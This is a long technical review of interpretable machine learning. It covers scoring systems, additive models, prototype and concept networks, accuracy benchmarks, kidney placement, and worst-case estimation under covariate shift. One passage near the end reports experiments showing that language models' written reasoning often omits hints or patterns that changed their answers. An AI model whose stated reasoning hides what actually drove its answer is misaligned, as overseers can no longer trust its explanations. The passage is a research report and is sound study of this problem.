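A simpler way to get a scoring system is to fit an ordinary logistic regression and round its weights. *FasterRisk* (Liu, Zhong and colleagues, 2022) gives an example in which the weights are 1.45, 0.87, 0.83, 0.47, 0.23 and 0.15. Rounding turns them into 1, 1, 1, 0, 0 and 0, which removes three features and gives the first the same weight as the second.

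Some analysts avoid this by scaling the weights up until the largest is 5 and then rounding. Fewer features disappear, but the larger weights push the probabilities towards 0 and 1. Ustun and Rudin tested this on records of 22,530 released prisoners, allowing at most five features. The scaled-up score had an AUC of 0.692, close to RiskSLIM's 0.699, but its predicted risks differed from the observed rates by 24.2 percentage points on average, against 2.4 for RiskSLIM. AUC does not measure this error, yet a judge who released everyone with a predicted risk below some threshold would make quite different decisions with the two scores.

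RiskSLIM approximates the log loss with flat surfaces that never rise above it. The approximation is much easier to minimise, and its minimum is a loss that no scoring system can beat. The algorithm adds surfaces and splits the range of possible points until the loss of its best scoring system reaches that minimum. In an artificial problem with 50,000 cases and 20 features, it found a good scoring system after nine minutes and the best one after almost four hours. With a 20-minute limit, it proved its scoring system optimal on only two of six real datasets.

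This search lets users add their own requirements. For example, a hospital can insist that a score use at most three age thresholds. If the search finishes and the best score under all the requirements is still poor, the hospital knows that its requirements were too strict.

FasterRisk gives up the proof to run faster. It builds a set of features one at a time, keeping the ten best sets at each step, and then collects many other sets that do almost as well. For each set, it tries multiplying the coefficients by a range of values before rounding them. It divides the total score by the same multiplier before calculating the probability, which avoids the overconfidence of ordinary scaling. It returns a collection of scores within minutes. Two of its scores for breast lesions had AUCs of 0.853 and 0.859 on held-back cases. One subtracts two points for an oval shape, while the other ignores oval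 shapes and adds a point for being 45 or older. Doctors can choose the one that makes more sense to them.

Work from 2026 mostly changes the goal of the search. *Buffered AUC maximization for scoring systems via mixed-integer optimization* (2026) limits the number of questions instead of the number of terms, since one question about age can produce several terms. *Learning an Interpretable Risk Scoring System for Maximizing Decision Net Benefit* (2026) trains the score to make the resulting decisions as useful as possible, whereas RiskSLIM trains it to give accurate probabilities. Training for useful decisions seems better when a hospital already knows how much worse a missed case is than a false alarm, but the resulting score may work poorly at a hospital that weighs those errors differently.

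Other researchers want still shorter scores. Georgantas and Richiardi (2026), in *Gradient Boosted Risk Scores*, build theirs with gradient boosting, which adds small models one after another to correct the remaining errors. On classification problems, their scores needed 60% fewer rules on average than scores from AutoScore, an existing tool for clinical scores. *Automatic Construction of Clinical Scoring Systems with LLM Agents* (2026) argues that AutoScore's totals can grow too large to use comfortably at the bedside, and favours checklists with equally weighted items.

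### Additive models and the asthma case

A score with an item for "75 or older" treats a patient of 74 and one of 40 alike. An additive model replaces the points for age with a curve, and does the same for every other feature:

ln(*p* / (1 − *p*)) = *b* + *f*₁(*x*₁) + *f*₂(*x*₂) + … + *f*ₙ(*x*ₙ).

The left side is the logarithm of the odds, *b* is a constant, and each *f* is the curve for one feature. A graph of each curve shows the user how much a feature, such as a patient's age or blood pressure, adds to the prediction. The model calculates its prediction from these contributions, whereas an attribution method assigns shares to the features afterwards.

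The most widely used modern version is the explainable boosting machine, developed at Microsoft Research. *Pushing the Boundaries of Interpretability* (Liyanage and Thayasivam, 2025) describes how it learns. The algorithm cycles through the features, fitting a very small decision tree for each one to the remaining errors. Because each tree uses a single feature, all the trees for age, for example, add up to one age curve. The algorithm repeats this process on different samples of the data and averages the curves. It can also add terms for pairs of features, which users see as coloured grids.

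One of the best-known mistakes in medical machine learning appeared in an additive model that Caruana and colleagues trained in 2015 to predict which pneumonia patients would die. The model gave patients with asthma a lower risk, although asthma makes pneumonia more dangerous. Padmanabhan, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *Explainable Machine Learning in Healthcare*, attribute this to the aggressive care that asthma patients typically receive. They present the case as a failure of a black-box model, although the model was additive. An opaque model could easily have learned the same pattern from the same records, but the additive model had a separate term for asthma, so anyone who looked at that term could see that it wrongly lowered the predicted risk.

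An ordinary test on held-back records would not have caught this, because asthma patients also did better in those records and the term made the predictions more accurate. But if a hospital used the model to decide whom to send home, asthma patients would lose the care that had kept their risk low.

The structure also lets an analyst repair the model by setting the asthma term to zero, or to a value that doctors think is right, without changing the other curves. Removing asthma from the data before training is less reliable, since a related feature, such as an inhaler prescription, could pick up the same pattern. Either way, someone with medical knowledge has to look through the curves, and they could miss mistakes less obvious than this one.

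Additive models get harder to read as they gain terms for pairs of features. Zapata Gonzalez (2026), in *A Step Towards Inherently Interpretable Causal Machine Learning Models for Decision Support*, lists interactions among the main limitations of these models. If age has its own curve and also appears in one grid with blood pressure and another with weight, no single graph shows the full effect of age. Explainable boosting machines can also include terms that combine three features, but the standard overview graphs leave these out.

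Liyanage and Thayasivam tried to improve these models by tuning their settings. This hardly changed the AUC, which stayed at 0.929 on census data used to predict who earns over $50,000. Training time fell from about 240 seconds to 26. When they also penalised differences between the shares of men and women predicted to have high incomes, the AUC was 0.928, and sex fell from the fourth most important feature to the tenth. So a developer can change which features a model relies on while barely reducing its AUC. But sex may still affect the predictions indirectly, because the census data also includes a column with the values "husband" and "wife".

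They also tried starting the additive model from the predictions of another model, which used features found by a neural network. This raised the AUC on credit card fraud from 0.983 to 0.984. But if the final prediction still includes those starting values, the curves no longer account for all of it.

### A separate formula for each case

The models described so far use the same rules or curves for every case. *Interpretable by Design Tabular Prediction via In-Context Local Linear Learning* (Eisenberg, Berger and Lindenbaum, 2026) introduces TICL³, a method that gives each case its own formula. TICL³ relies on a tabular foundation model, a large network that can make predictions about a new table of data without further training.

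TICL³ first fits one linear formula to the network's predictions for the whole table. For each new case, it uses the network's internal representation to find the 400 most similar training cases, fits a second linear formula to the first formula's errors on those cases, and adds the two formulas together. For a loan applicant, the result might be a list of weights for income, debt and missed payments. These weights produce the prediction, so the explanation always matches the model, unlike a surrogate's. On average, the method is about one percentage point less accurate than the network it learns from.

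But the formula does not show how the network first determines which earlier applicants count as similar. An applicant's postcode could have a weight of zero and still affect the decision by changing the comparison group. Eisenberg and colleagues acknowledge this, and add that a small change in a case can bring in different neighbours and substantially change the explanation. In a faster variant that blends formulas prepared in advance, every weight was zero for 43.8% of the real cases they examined, so the user would learn nothing about the features.

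A bank also cannot inspect all the formulas before it uses the model, because they do not exist until applicants arrive. It could read the shared formula, but on ten datasets that formula alone was right 76% of the time, compared with 90% after the local correction. Much of the method's accuracy therefore comes from corrections that nobody can review beforehand. This makes the method a weaker safeguard against mistakes like the asthma one than a single set of curves.

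### Prototypes and concepts for images

None of these models works directly on an X-ray, because a single pixel means nothing on its own. One alternative is a part-prototype network, which classifies an image by comparing pieces of it with pieces of training images. Rudin describes one that identifies birds. It classifies a bird as a clay-coloured sparrow because its head, throat and feathers resemble those of clay-coloured sparrows in the training set.

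The first layers are those of an ordinary neural network, and turn each region of the image into a list of numbers. An added layer holds the prototypes, each of which corresponds to a region of some training image. The network measures how close each prototype is to the regions of the new image and takes the best match. The score for a class is a weighted sum:

score = *w*₁ × (similarity to prototype 1) + *w*₂ × (similarity to prototype 2) + …

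The user sees each prototype next to the region it matched, along with the similarity and the weight. The network uses these numbers, so the display is faithful to that part of the calculation, but it doesn't show why the network counts two regions as similar. The early layers calculate the similarity, and they are as opaque as any other network. A radiologist who sees two cloudy patches of lung side by side will assume they match because both are cloudy, but they may match because the two images have the same contrast or came from the same scanner. The pictures could then make a shortcut look like medical reasoning.

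A concept bottleneck model uses words instead of examples. One part of the model looks at the X-ray and estimates whether it shows certain things that doctors have named in advance, such as fluid around the lung. A second part, often a simple linear formula, predicts the diagnosis from those estimates alone:

image → concepts → diagnosis.

The radiologist can read and correct the concepts. If the model reports fluid where there is none, she can change that value to zero and get a new prediction. The developers need training images labeled for every concept as well as for the diagnosis, and the labeling takes a lot of expert time.

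Concept values can carry hidden information, which is a weakness of these models. Suppose two images show no fluid, and the model gives them fluid probabilities of 0.02 and 0.04. A radiologist would read both as "no fluid". But if the two parts of the model train together, the part that predicts concepts can learn to give slightly higher values to images from a hospital with many pneumonia patients, and the part that predicts the diagnosis can learn to raise the risk in response. This would bring back the hospital shortcut that Zech and colleagues worried about, under the label "fluid". If the radiologist corrected the fluid value, that would also erase the hidden signal, so fixing a true error in a concept could make the diagnosis worse.

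Developers can reduce the leak by training the parts separately and passing on only a yes or no for each concept. The diagnosis then can't draw on anything the list of concepts leaves out, which may make it less accurate. Even without a leak, the radiologist can't see why the model reported fluid.

### Coefficients are not causes

A model that people can read does not necessarily describe how the world works. The two breast lesion scores, for example, predict about equally well but disagree about whether an oval shape matters. Angelino and colleagues say that CORELS models are for prediction only and are not suitable for making policy. The models are not causal, and they don't account for some errors being worse than others or for the cost of collecting the information.

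Suppose an additive model predicts heart attacks from weight and blood pressure, and a doctor wants to know how much losing 10 kilograms would reduce a patient's risk. The model's weight curve can mislead the doctor because it compares people of different weights who have the same blood pressure, and losing weight would probably lower the patient's blood pressure too. The curve would then understate the benefit. In other cases the curve could overstate the benefit, for example if some illness both changes people's weight and damages their hearts.

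Zapata Gonzalez proposes starting from a diagram of which variables affect which others. The analyst fits a readable model to each variable, using only its direct causes as inputs. For example, to find out how losing weight would affect risk, she changes the weight, then recalculates blood pressure, then the risk. Experts can draw the diagram, or an algorithm can suggest one from the data, but Zapata Gonzalez accepts that in practice nobody can confirm it is exactly right.

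## Do interpretable models cost accuracy?

Rudin says that for tables of meaningful features, such as age, income or number of prior offences, the best interpretable model is often about as accurate as the best opaque one. For such data, she thinks banks are mostly wrong in their usual fear that an interpretable model will make more mistakes than a neural network.

This claim is about the best model of each kind. A carelessly made rule list may do much worse than a neural network. The claim also assumes carefully prepared features and data, and it does not cover raw images.

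The most famous evidence is a list of three rules that predicts rearrest in Florida about as well as COMPAS. But the COMPAS formula also seems to be simple, so this doesn't show whether three rules could match boosted trees, a standard opaque method for tabular data that adds up hundreds of small decision trees. Other early comparisons are more relevant. On data about New York's electrical grid, which Rudin worked on, machine learning methods differed in accuracy by at most 1%. *An Interpretable Deep Learning Model for General Insurance Pricing* (Laub, Pho and Wong, 2025) also cites a 2023 study by Wang and colleagues in which interpretable models predicted reoffending as well as opaque ones did.

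### Why a simple model may exist

On many datasets, a large number of quite different models fit about equally well. Researchers call these models the Rashomon set, after Kurosawa's film in which witnesses give conflicting accounts of the same killing. Rudin also argues, on theoretical grounds, that a large and varied set probably contains a model that people can understand.

Let *L*(*f*) be the average loss of a model *f*, and let *f*\* be the best model in the family *F* that the analyst is considering. Then

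Rashomon set = { *f* in *F* : *L*(*f*) ≤ *L*(*f*\*) + *ε* },

where *ε* (epsilon) is the extra loss that the analyst will accept. An *ε* of one percentage point of error means accepting up to 100 more wrong decisions per 10,000 cases.

Later work from Rudin's group added that noisy outcomes make the set larger. A simple case shows why. Suppose a share *q* of the labels flips at random. A model with an error rate of *e* on the original labels now has a measured error rate of

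*e*(1 − *q*) + (1 − *e*)*q* = *q* + (1 − 2*q*)*e*.

The gap between any two models' error rates is therefore multiplied by 1 − 2*q*. If 30% of the labels flip, models with error rates of 5% and 10% have measured error rates of 32% and 34%. An analyst who accepts up to two extra points of error would have rejected the second model before the flips but now keeps it.

The meaning of the smaller gap depends on where the noise comes from. If chance affects who gets arrested again, no model can predict that part, and the gap is as small as it looks. But if hospital staff recorded diagnoses wrongly, the five-point difference still affects patients, and the people testing the models measure a smaller one because the labels are wrong.

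The argument can also fail because of interactions between features. For example, a disease might occur when a person has exactly one of two gene variants, each carried independently by half the population. An additive model with no term for the pair can do no better than give everyone a 50% risk, while a tree that splits on both variants is always right. If the disease instead depended on whether a person had an odd number of variants out of ten, the tree would need 1,024 end points. A large Rashomon set may not help if it consists mostly of neural networks with different parameters that compute nearly the same function. Even if a good simple model exists, the analyst still has to find it.

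### An AUC of 0.917 against 0.900

Selbæk and Hammer (2026), in *Evaluating Explanation Methods by the Predictors They Induce*, compared models on eight public classification datasets, on subjects such as diabetes, heart disease and spam. Four kinds of opaque model had an average AUC of 0.917, compared with 0.900 for an additive model with one smooth curve per feature and 0.883 for a linear model. Choosing the best opaque model for each dataset would probably give a somewhat higher average, since 0.917 is an average over all four kinds. The additive model had no terms for pairs of features, and Selbæk and Hammer attributed its remaining disadvantage to interactions.

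They also converted a popular kind of attribution for the opaque models into one curve per feature, then added the curves to rebuild the predictions. The rebuilt predictions had an AUC of 0.895, slightly below the additive model's. So a loan officer who relied on these curves to understand an opaque model would learn about as much as from an additive model. The opaque model's extra accuracy comes mostly from interactions between features, which the curves leave out.

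An AUC gap of 0.017 means that out of 10,000 pairs of one positive and one negative case, the additive model puts 170 more in the wrong order. To turn this into decisions, suppose that 1,000 of 10,000 patients are ill and that the hospital accepts 900 false alarms. If the scores of ill and healthy patients follow bell curves of equal width, the share of ill patients that a model finds is

sensitivity = Φ(√2 × Φ⁻¹(AUC) − 1.28),

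where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. The opaque model finds about 751 of the ill patients and the additive model about 702. Roughly 50 more missed patients per 10,000 would be a serious cost in cancer screening if nobody else looked at the scans. It would matter much less if a missed patient came back for another test a month later.

### Kidneys that are hard to place

In the United States, a kidney from a deceased donor is offered to patients one at a time down a ranked list, and it can deteriorate before anyone accepts it. Nearly 30% of the kidneys recovered in 2023 were never transplanted. The organisations that place kidneys can offer them out of order to save time, but this is unfair to the patients they skip.

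In *When Should AI Decide, Defer, and Deviate?*, Pollack, Daillak and colleagues (2026) trained models to predict whether someone would accept a kidney within the first 100 offers. Their system combines two readable models, a decision tree and a set of 80 rules taken from a random forest (a large collection of trees). Each makes a recommendation only when the 99% confidence interval for its predicted probability of acceptance lies entirely above or below two-thirds. That threshold follows from treating a possible wasted kidney as twice as bad as an unnecessary departure from the list. When the two recommendations conflict or neither model makes one, the system uses the prediction of XGBoost, an opaque boosted-tree model.

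On 21,574 test kidneys, the system was right 80.2% of the time and XGBoost alone 81.5%, a difference of about 130 errors per 10,000 kidneys. The loss falls very unevenly:

| Which readable models were sure enough | Share of kidneys | Accuracy of rules | Accuracy of XGBoost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both, and they agreed | 79.4% | 84.9% | 85.3% |
| Only the tree | 7.8% | 56.5% | 65.8% |
| Only the rules from the forest | 6.4% | 60.6% | 65.3% |
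| Neither, or they conflicted | 6.5% | none | 70.4% |

About two-thirds of the extra loss of accuracy comes from the 14.2% of kidneys on which only one readable model was sure enough to decide. Letting XGBoost decide those cases too looks like an easy improvement. Overall accuracy would rise to about 81.2%, and readable models would still decide almost four-fifths of all cases.

The 80.2% slightly overstates the accuracy of the readable models, because it includes the kidneys that XGBoost classified. The tree alone was right 78.8% of the time, making about 270 more errors per 10,000 kidneys than XGBoost. Some of the differences between models involve kidneys that patients could have used. Of 2,738 wasted kidneys outside the lowest-quality group, the combined system would have flagged 1,920 for faster placement, and XGBoost would have flagged 2,079.

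### Falls in hospital and claims on car insurance

In *An interpretable data-driven approach to optimizing clinical fall risk assessment*, Ganjkhanloo, Springer and colleagues (2025) had an algorithm choose new weights for an 18-item score that nurses at three Johns Hopkins hospitals already use to identify patients likely to fall. The new weights, together with some extra information from patient records, raised the AUC from 0.86 to 0.91. XGBoost reached 0.94, so most of the improvement over the old score did not require an opaque model.

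However, the researchers labelled patients mainly by how many intensive preventive measures nurses had taken, rather than by whether they fell. Only 498 of 54,207 hospital stays included a fall, and because nurses work to prevent falls, labels based only on falls would make well-protected patients look safe. The AUCs therefore mostly measure agreement with the nurses' behaviour. Of the 498 stays with a fall, 108 had the low-risk label.

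The study's counts of actual falls are less encouraging. The new score put 249 of the 498 stays with a fall into its highest risk category, compared with 183 for the old score. But it put about 80% more patients into that category overall, and the share of them who fell dropped from 2.5% to 1.9%. The new score also gives no points for a fall in the six months before admission, which was worth five points in the old score, and a nurse could see that this is odd.

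Laub and colleagues found no loss of accuracy in insurance pricing. They used 163,212 Belgian car insurance policies to predict how many claims each would produce. Their additive model uses small neural networks for most of its curves and has five terms for pairs of features. It had lower error than both boosted trees and an ordinary neural network on all three measures.

The margins were tiny, though. Over 10,000 policies, the additive model's predictions missed by a total of 2,157 claims, compared with 2,172 for the neural network and 2,177 for a traditional linear model. Another test sample could easily change the order. An explainable boosting machine, another additive model, missed by 2,250, so the choice among readable models mattered more here than the choice between readable and opaque ones. The argument about noise implies small differences in this case, because car accidents depend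 heavily on chance.

### Public benchmarks

A single study may happen to use data that suit one kind of model, so collections of many datasets are a better guide. Eisenberg and colleagues tested models on four of them. Their table of average accuracy includes TICL³, the method that builds a separate formula for each case:

| Model | CC-18 (69 datasets) | TabArena-Lite (38) | TALENT (181) | BeyondArena (98) |
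|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pretrained network (TabICLv2) | 87.2% | 88.0% | 83.0% | 83.9% |
| TICL³ | 85.6% | 87.7% | 81.7% | 83.3% |
| Boosted trees (CatBoost) | 84.9% | 86.6% | 79.9% | 82.4% |
| Explainable boosting machine | 84.0% | 86.5% | 77.9% | 82.5% |
| Logistic regression | 76.4% | 80.6% | 73.8% | 78.0% |

The explainable boosting machine is as accurate as boosted trees on two collections, and less accurate by 0.9 and 2 percentage points on the others. Rudin's claim therefore holds up fairly well against boosted trees. It holds up less well against the pretrained network, which learned from other tables beforehand and has an error rate 1.4 to 5.1 percentage points lower than the explainable boosting machine's. This gap may be smaller on large datasets, because the comparison allowed at most 1,600 training rows and pretraining probably helps most when data are scarce.

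*TabArena* (2025) introduced a benchmark of 51 datasets, chosen from 1,053, and researchers keep it up to date. In the ranking of 37 methods in *Thinking in Depth* (2026), pretrained networks take the first eight places. The best boosted-tree method ranks twelfth, and linear models take three of the last five places. The ranking omits explainable boosting machines, rule lists and scoring systems, so it cannot show whether the best interpretable model performs as well as the top-ranked methods.

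Such rankings can also make small differences look large. TabArena uses Elo ratings, a system from chess, and treats each dataset as a match that the model with the lower error wins. The top pretrained network leads the best boosted trees by 400 points, which means winning about 91% of matches, however small the margins. Tschalzev, Lüdtke and colleagues (2026), in *Lost in Aggregation*, showed that a model could top the ranking by coming sixth on every dataset. They also found nine datasets on which no newer model improved on older methods. A hospital only needs a model that works on its own data, so it should compare models on that data.

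*Xiaomi-TabLDM* (2026), a company's report on its own pretrained network, compares prediction errors on the 13 TabArena datasets with numeric outcomes. On average, the best method for each dataset had an error 8 to 9% lower than tuned boosted trees and 40% lower than a basic linear model. Plain linear models clearly lose accuracy on many tables.

### Mistakes that a readable model brings to light

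A hospital should weigh these losses against the mistakes that people can find by reading a model. Pollack and colleagues had an AI agent compare the 113 rules in their system with published medical research. It recommended keeping 62, sending 43 to doctors for review and reversing eight. Six of the eight concerned donors with acute kidney injury. The rules treated these donors' kidneys as hard to place because transplant centres had often refused them, but recent studies suggest that selected kidneys of this kind can do well.

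The rules that the agent did not recommend keeping as they are affect about 1,260 of every 10,000 kidneys. The system makes about 130 more errors per 10,000 than XGBoost, so reviewing these rules would make up for the lost accuracy if it improved the decision in a little over a tenth of the affected cases. Nobody knows yet whether it would, because clinicians have not confirmed the agent's recommendations. Standard accuracy figures can't measure this benefit either, because they count a departure from past practice as an error even when past practice was wrong.

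An opaque model's lead can come from a mistake. Lukas describes a complex model that beat a simpler one at predicting psychiatric readmission, but had partly learned from medication times that followed nurses' shift changes. The lead can also shrink when conditions change. On later loans, a neural network's AUC fell by 0.039 from its training level, while that of a regression with eight expert-chosen features rose by 0.020. In Lukas's intensive-care records, however, the neural network kept a small lead on the later data.

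A hospital could also train a readable model to find errors in its data, correct them, and then train an opaque model to make the decisions. This would keep much of the accuracy, but the hospital would still have no direct way to check whether the opaque model had learned some other mistake.

### Images and text

For images, the loss of accuracy depends on how much of the model has to be readable. In *This Looks Like That* (2019), Chen, Li and colleagues introduced the network that recognises birds by comparing parts of pictures. Adding prototypes to ordinary image networks lowered their accuracy by at most 3.5 percentage points, and combining several prototype networks recovered most of that loss. These figures are for partly readable models, since the early layers stay opaque.

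Text poses a similar problem. A language model could read a doctor's notes and answer fixed questions, such as whether the patient has chest pain, and a scoring system could then add up the answers. Anyone could check the answers against the notes and redo the addition, but they still couldn't see how the language model arrived at its answers.

Making the language model itself readable is much harder. In *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits* (2025), Gao and colleagues at OpenAI trained small language models in which most of the connection weights were zero. They could then trace how a model did simple tasks, such as choosing the right closing quotation mark. But removing more connections made the models less capable, and the researchers had trouble keeping them readable beyond tens of millions of non-zero parameters. The leading language models of late 2026 are far larger,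 and nobody can follow their computation from question to answer.

Many of these models write out their reasoning before they answer. The model uses this text to compute its answer, so the text is more than a post-hoc explanation. A loan officer could read it and notice that the model had used the wrong income. But the model can also use information that isn't in the text.

Turpin and colleagues tested this in *Language Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (2023) by giving models example questions whose correct answer was always (A). The models then chose (A) more often on new questions, and wrote plausible reasons that almost never mentioned the pattern. In a 2025 experiment, Anthropic researchers put hints into questions. Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned the hint in only about 25% of the cases where it had changed the answer. Both experiments used older models, and newer ones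 may behave differently. But a loan officer who finds nothing wrong in a model's written reasoning still can't tell whether the applicant's postcode affected the decision.

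## How does worst-case estimation make a classifier cautious?

An interpretable model can be as overconfident as any other. The three rules for Florida defendants predict no arrest for an 85-year-old with one prior offence, whether or not the training data included anyone of that age. Worst-case estimation addresses this during training by moving predicted probabilities towards even odds for kinds of cases that the training data hardly cover. Ziebart's 2015 grant supported this line of research. *Robust Classification Under Sample Selection Bias* (Liu and Ziebart, 2014) introduced the basic method, robust bias-aware prediction.

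### A game over the missing labels

Liu and Ziebart set up the problem as a game between a predictor and an adversary. In an invented example, a hospital has records of 100 patients, 30 of whom had pneumonia. Ninety of the patients are under 65 and 10 are 65 or older. A second hospital wants to use a classifier trained on these records, but 90% of its patients are 65 or older.

The predictor first chooses a probability of pneumonia for each age group. The adversary then chooses the true rates to maximize the predictor's log loss, which counts only patients at the second hospital. The adversary's rates must match the statistics that the researchers measured on the training data. In this example, the only statistic is the total of 30 ill patients.

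Suppose the predictor gives every patient a 30% chance of illness. The adversary can then make all the older patients ill. They account for 10 of the 30 cases in the training records, so 20 of the 90 younger patients must be ill as well. With base-2 logarithms, the average log loss at the second hospital is then 1.64, whereas predicting 50% for everyone would give a loss of exactly 1 whichever labels are true.

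The predictor's best estimate is about 50% for older patients and 28% for younger ones. Its loss is 0.985 per patient for any rates that fit the total. If older patients have pneumonia 30% of the time, as younger ones do, predicting 30% for everyone would have given a loss of only 0.88. The best estimate has a slightly higher loss in that case, but it rules out a much higher loss in others.

### From the game to a formula

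Let *x* be a case's features and *y* its label. *P*(train)(*x*) and *P*(use)(*x*) are how common cases with features *x* are in the training data and in use. *P*(*y* | *x*) is the predictor's probability for a label, and *Q*(*y* | *x*) is the adversary's. Φ(*x*, *y*) is a list of numbers describing a case together with a label, such as the patient's age if the label is "pneumonia" and 0 if it is "healthy". The game is

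min over *P*, max over *Q*, of the average of −log *P*(*y* | *x*),

where *x* comes from *P*(use) and *y* from *Q*. The adversary's labels must give the same average Φ(*x*, *y*) on the training cases as the real labels do.

The predictor and the adversary can swap turns without changing the result, because expected log loss is convex in *P* and linear in *Q*. If the adversary moves first, the predictor does best by copying *Q*, since the true probabilities give the lowest expected log loss.

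Second, the predictor's loss is then the entropy of the labels, which measures how unpredictable they are. The adversary therefore looks for the most unpredictable labels that fit the training data. The game becomes a search for the *P* that maximises

*H* = −Σₓ *P*(use)(*x*) Σ_y *P*(*y* | *x*) log *P*(*y* | *x*),

subject to the training averages.

Third, the method of Lagrange multipliers attaches a weight to each of these averages. Call the list of weights *θ* (theta). Setting the derivative for each *P*(*y* | *x*) to zero gives

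*P*(use)(*x*) × log *P*(*y* | *x*) = *P*(train)(*x*) × *θ*·Φ(*x*, *y*) + a term that is the same for every label.

The entropy counts cases by how common they are in use, while the constraints count them by how common they are in training. Dividing by *P*(use)(*x*) leaves the ratio of the two, *r*(*x*) = *P*(train)(*x*) / *P*(use)(*x*), and the final formula is

*P*(*y* | *x*) = exp[*r*(*x*) × *θ*·Φ(*x*, *y*)] / *Z*(*x*).

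The weighted sum *θ*·Φ(*x*, *y*) is the label's score, and *Z*(*x*) makes the probabilities add up to 1. If *r*(*x*) is 1 everywhere, the model is ordinary logistic regression.

Suppose the score for pneumonia is 3 higher than the score for "healthy". The probability of pneumonia is then 1 / (1 + e^(−3*r*)):

| Density ratio *r* | How common such images are in use | Probability of pneumonia |
|---|---|---|
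| 2 | Half as common as in training | 99.8% |
| 1 | Equally common | 95% |
| 0.2 | Five times as common | 65% |
| 0.01 | A hundred times as common | 51% |

When white dogs are absent from the training data but common in use, *r* is close to zero for a white dog, so the classifier gives "dog" and "cat" about 50% each instead of confidently choosing "cat".

However, the ratio only compares the two places. An image of a kind that is extremely rare in both can have a ratio of 1, so the classifier will be as confident about it as ordinary logistic regression would be. With a ratio of 2, it will be even more confident. Worst-case estimation therefore protects against a known change in the mix of cases, but much less against a single unusual case.

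### Training without labels from the new hospital

The weights *θ* should make the true labels at the second hospital as probable as possible, but nobody has those labels yet. Fortunately the calculation doesn't need them. For a single case, the gradient (the direction in which to change *θ*) is

*r*(*x*) × [Φ(*x*, *y*) − the model's average Φ for that case].

Averaging over the cases in use multiplies this by *P*(use)(*x*). Since *P*(use)(*x*) × *r*(*x*) = *P*(train)(*x*), the result is an average over training cases:

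gradient = average Φ with the real labels − average Φ with the model's predicted labels.

The algorithm starts with all weights at zero, calculates this difference on the training data, moves the weights a small step in the direction of the difference, and repeats until the two averages match. The problem is convex, so the algorithm cannot get stuck at a solution that is only locally best. It still needs unlabelled images from the second hospital to estimate *r*(*x*).

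### Importance weighting

Importance weighting, the standard remedy for covariate shift, uses the inverse of the same ratio. It multiplies each training case's loss by *P*(use)(*x*) / *P*(train)(*x*), so that the weighted training data resemble the cases in use. *Unbounded Density Ratio Estimation and Its Application to Covariate Shift Adaptation* (2026) still describes it as a widely adopted strategy. With unlimited training data and the right weights, it finds the model with the lowest loss in use.

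With limited data, a few cases can largely determine the result. In the two-hospital example, each older patient gets a weight of 9 and each younger one a weight of 0.11, so the ten older patients supply 90% of the total weight. If one more of them had been ill, the weighted rate of pneumonia would rise from 30% to 39%. By a standard formula for effective sample size, the 100 records carry about as much information as 12 equally weighted ones.

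The known guarantees for importance weighting require the average squared weight to be finite. When training cases and cases in use follow bell curves of equal width with different centres, this average is e^(*d*²), where *d* is the distance between the centres in standard deviations. It is therefore finite, and *Robust Fairness under Covariate Shift* (Rezaei, Liu and colleagues, 2020) is mistaken in saying that the requirement fails even when the centres differ slightly. But the average grows very quickly, reaching about 55 at *d* = 2, where 1,000 training cases are worth about 18 unweighted ones. *Estimating Unbounded Density Ratios* (2025) warns that the correction can be fragile under seemingly minor shifts.

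Liu and Ziebart show that importance weighting is the special case of their game in which the adversary has to match reweighted training averages on the cases in use. This requirement assumes that the ten older patients are a reliable guide to all older patients. The robust method does not assume this. Which method predicts better depends on whether the assumption is true.

### A limit on the average loss

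The game also gives a guarantee, which Liu, Reyzin and Ziebart (2015), in *Shift-Pessimistic Active Learning Using Robust Bias-Aware Prediction*, state as a theorem:

average log loss in use ≤ average entropy of the predictions in use.

The inequality holds because the entropy on the right is the loss against the worst labels that the adversary could choose. If the true labels are among the adversary's options, the loss against them cannot be higher. A hospital can calculate the right-hand side from unlabelled images, so it gets an upper limit on its loss before it knows any of the diagnoses.

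The theorem assumes that the true link between features and labels would reproduce the training averages exactly. With a finite sample it won't quite match them, so researchers let the adversary deviate from the averages by a margin based on the likely sampling error. If the sampling error has at most a 5% chance of exceeding that margin, the limit has at least a 95% chance of holding, provided the density estimates are also right.

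When a classifier with two labels makes an error, it has given the true label a probability of 50% or less, so its base-2 log loss is at least 1. The share of errors is therefore at most the average entropy. An average entropy of 0.1 limits errors to 10%, but a value of 0.9 guarantees almost nothing. The limit applies to the average over all patients, so a small group could still receive confident wrong predictions.

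### Too few constraints

In the two-hospital example, the predictor did not use some useful information. Suppose the records show pneumonia in 3 of the 10 older patients. Adding this count to the list of statistics forces the adversary to use a rate of 30% for older patients, which lowers the prediction for them from 50% to 30%. The slack matters because 3 out of 10 is weak evidence, consistent with true rates from about 7% to 65%.

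*Kernel Robust Bias-Aware Prediction under Covariate Shift* (Liu, Fathony and Ziebart, 2017) shows the same effect in an artificial example with two features. When the adversary had to match only simple averages, the log loss on cases in use was 0.74 and the entropy was 0.93. The model was confident mainly where few cases in use would occur, because that satisfied the constraints while reducing entropy the least. Adding squares and cubes of the features cut the log loss to 0.53 and the entropy to 0.73. In both versions the entropy was about 0.2 above the loss, which is consistent with the theorem.

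The usual way to add many constraints is to use a kernel, a function that measures how similar two cases are and replaces a long list of features. The added features restrict the adversary, whereas in most models they give the model more freedom to fit noise in the data. The density ratio still limits the classifier's confidence on unfamiliar cases.

### What the experiments found

In their first experiments, Liu and Ziebart used four public datasets, on mushrooms, cars, tic-tac-toe and nursery applications. They created the shift by drawing training sets that overrepresented some kinds of cases. On all four datasets, the robust method's average log loss over 50 such draws was significantly below 1, the score for even odds. Ordinary logistic regression and importance weighting did significantly worse than even odds on three of the datasets. Both did better than the robust method on the nursery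 data, where the patterns in the training sample carried over to the test data.

The later kernel experiments also report accuracy, which shows more directly whether caution prevents mistakes. In this table, "no information" is the log loss from giving every label the same probability:

| Dataset | No information | Robust | Logistic regression | Importance weighting | Accuracy, robust | Accuracy, logistic |
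|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Vehicle | 2.00 | 1.92 | 16.41 | 87.69 | 38% | 37% |
| Segment | 2.81 | 2.53 | 9.62 | 83.75 | 71% | 70% |
| Sat | 2.81 | 2.44 | 205.27 | 111.57 | 33% | 30% |
| Abalone | 1.58 | 1.58 | 8.52 | 6.91 | 46% | 43% |
| Digits 3 and 8 | 1.00 | 0.39 | 0.46 | 0.41 | 88% | 86% |
| Digits 7 and 9 | 1.00 | 0.42 | 0.44 | 0.49 | 87% | 85% |

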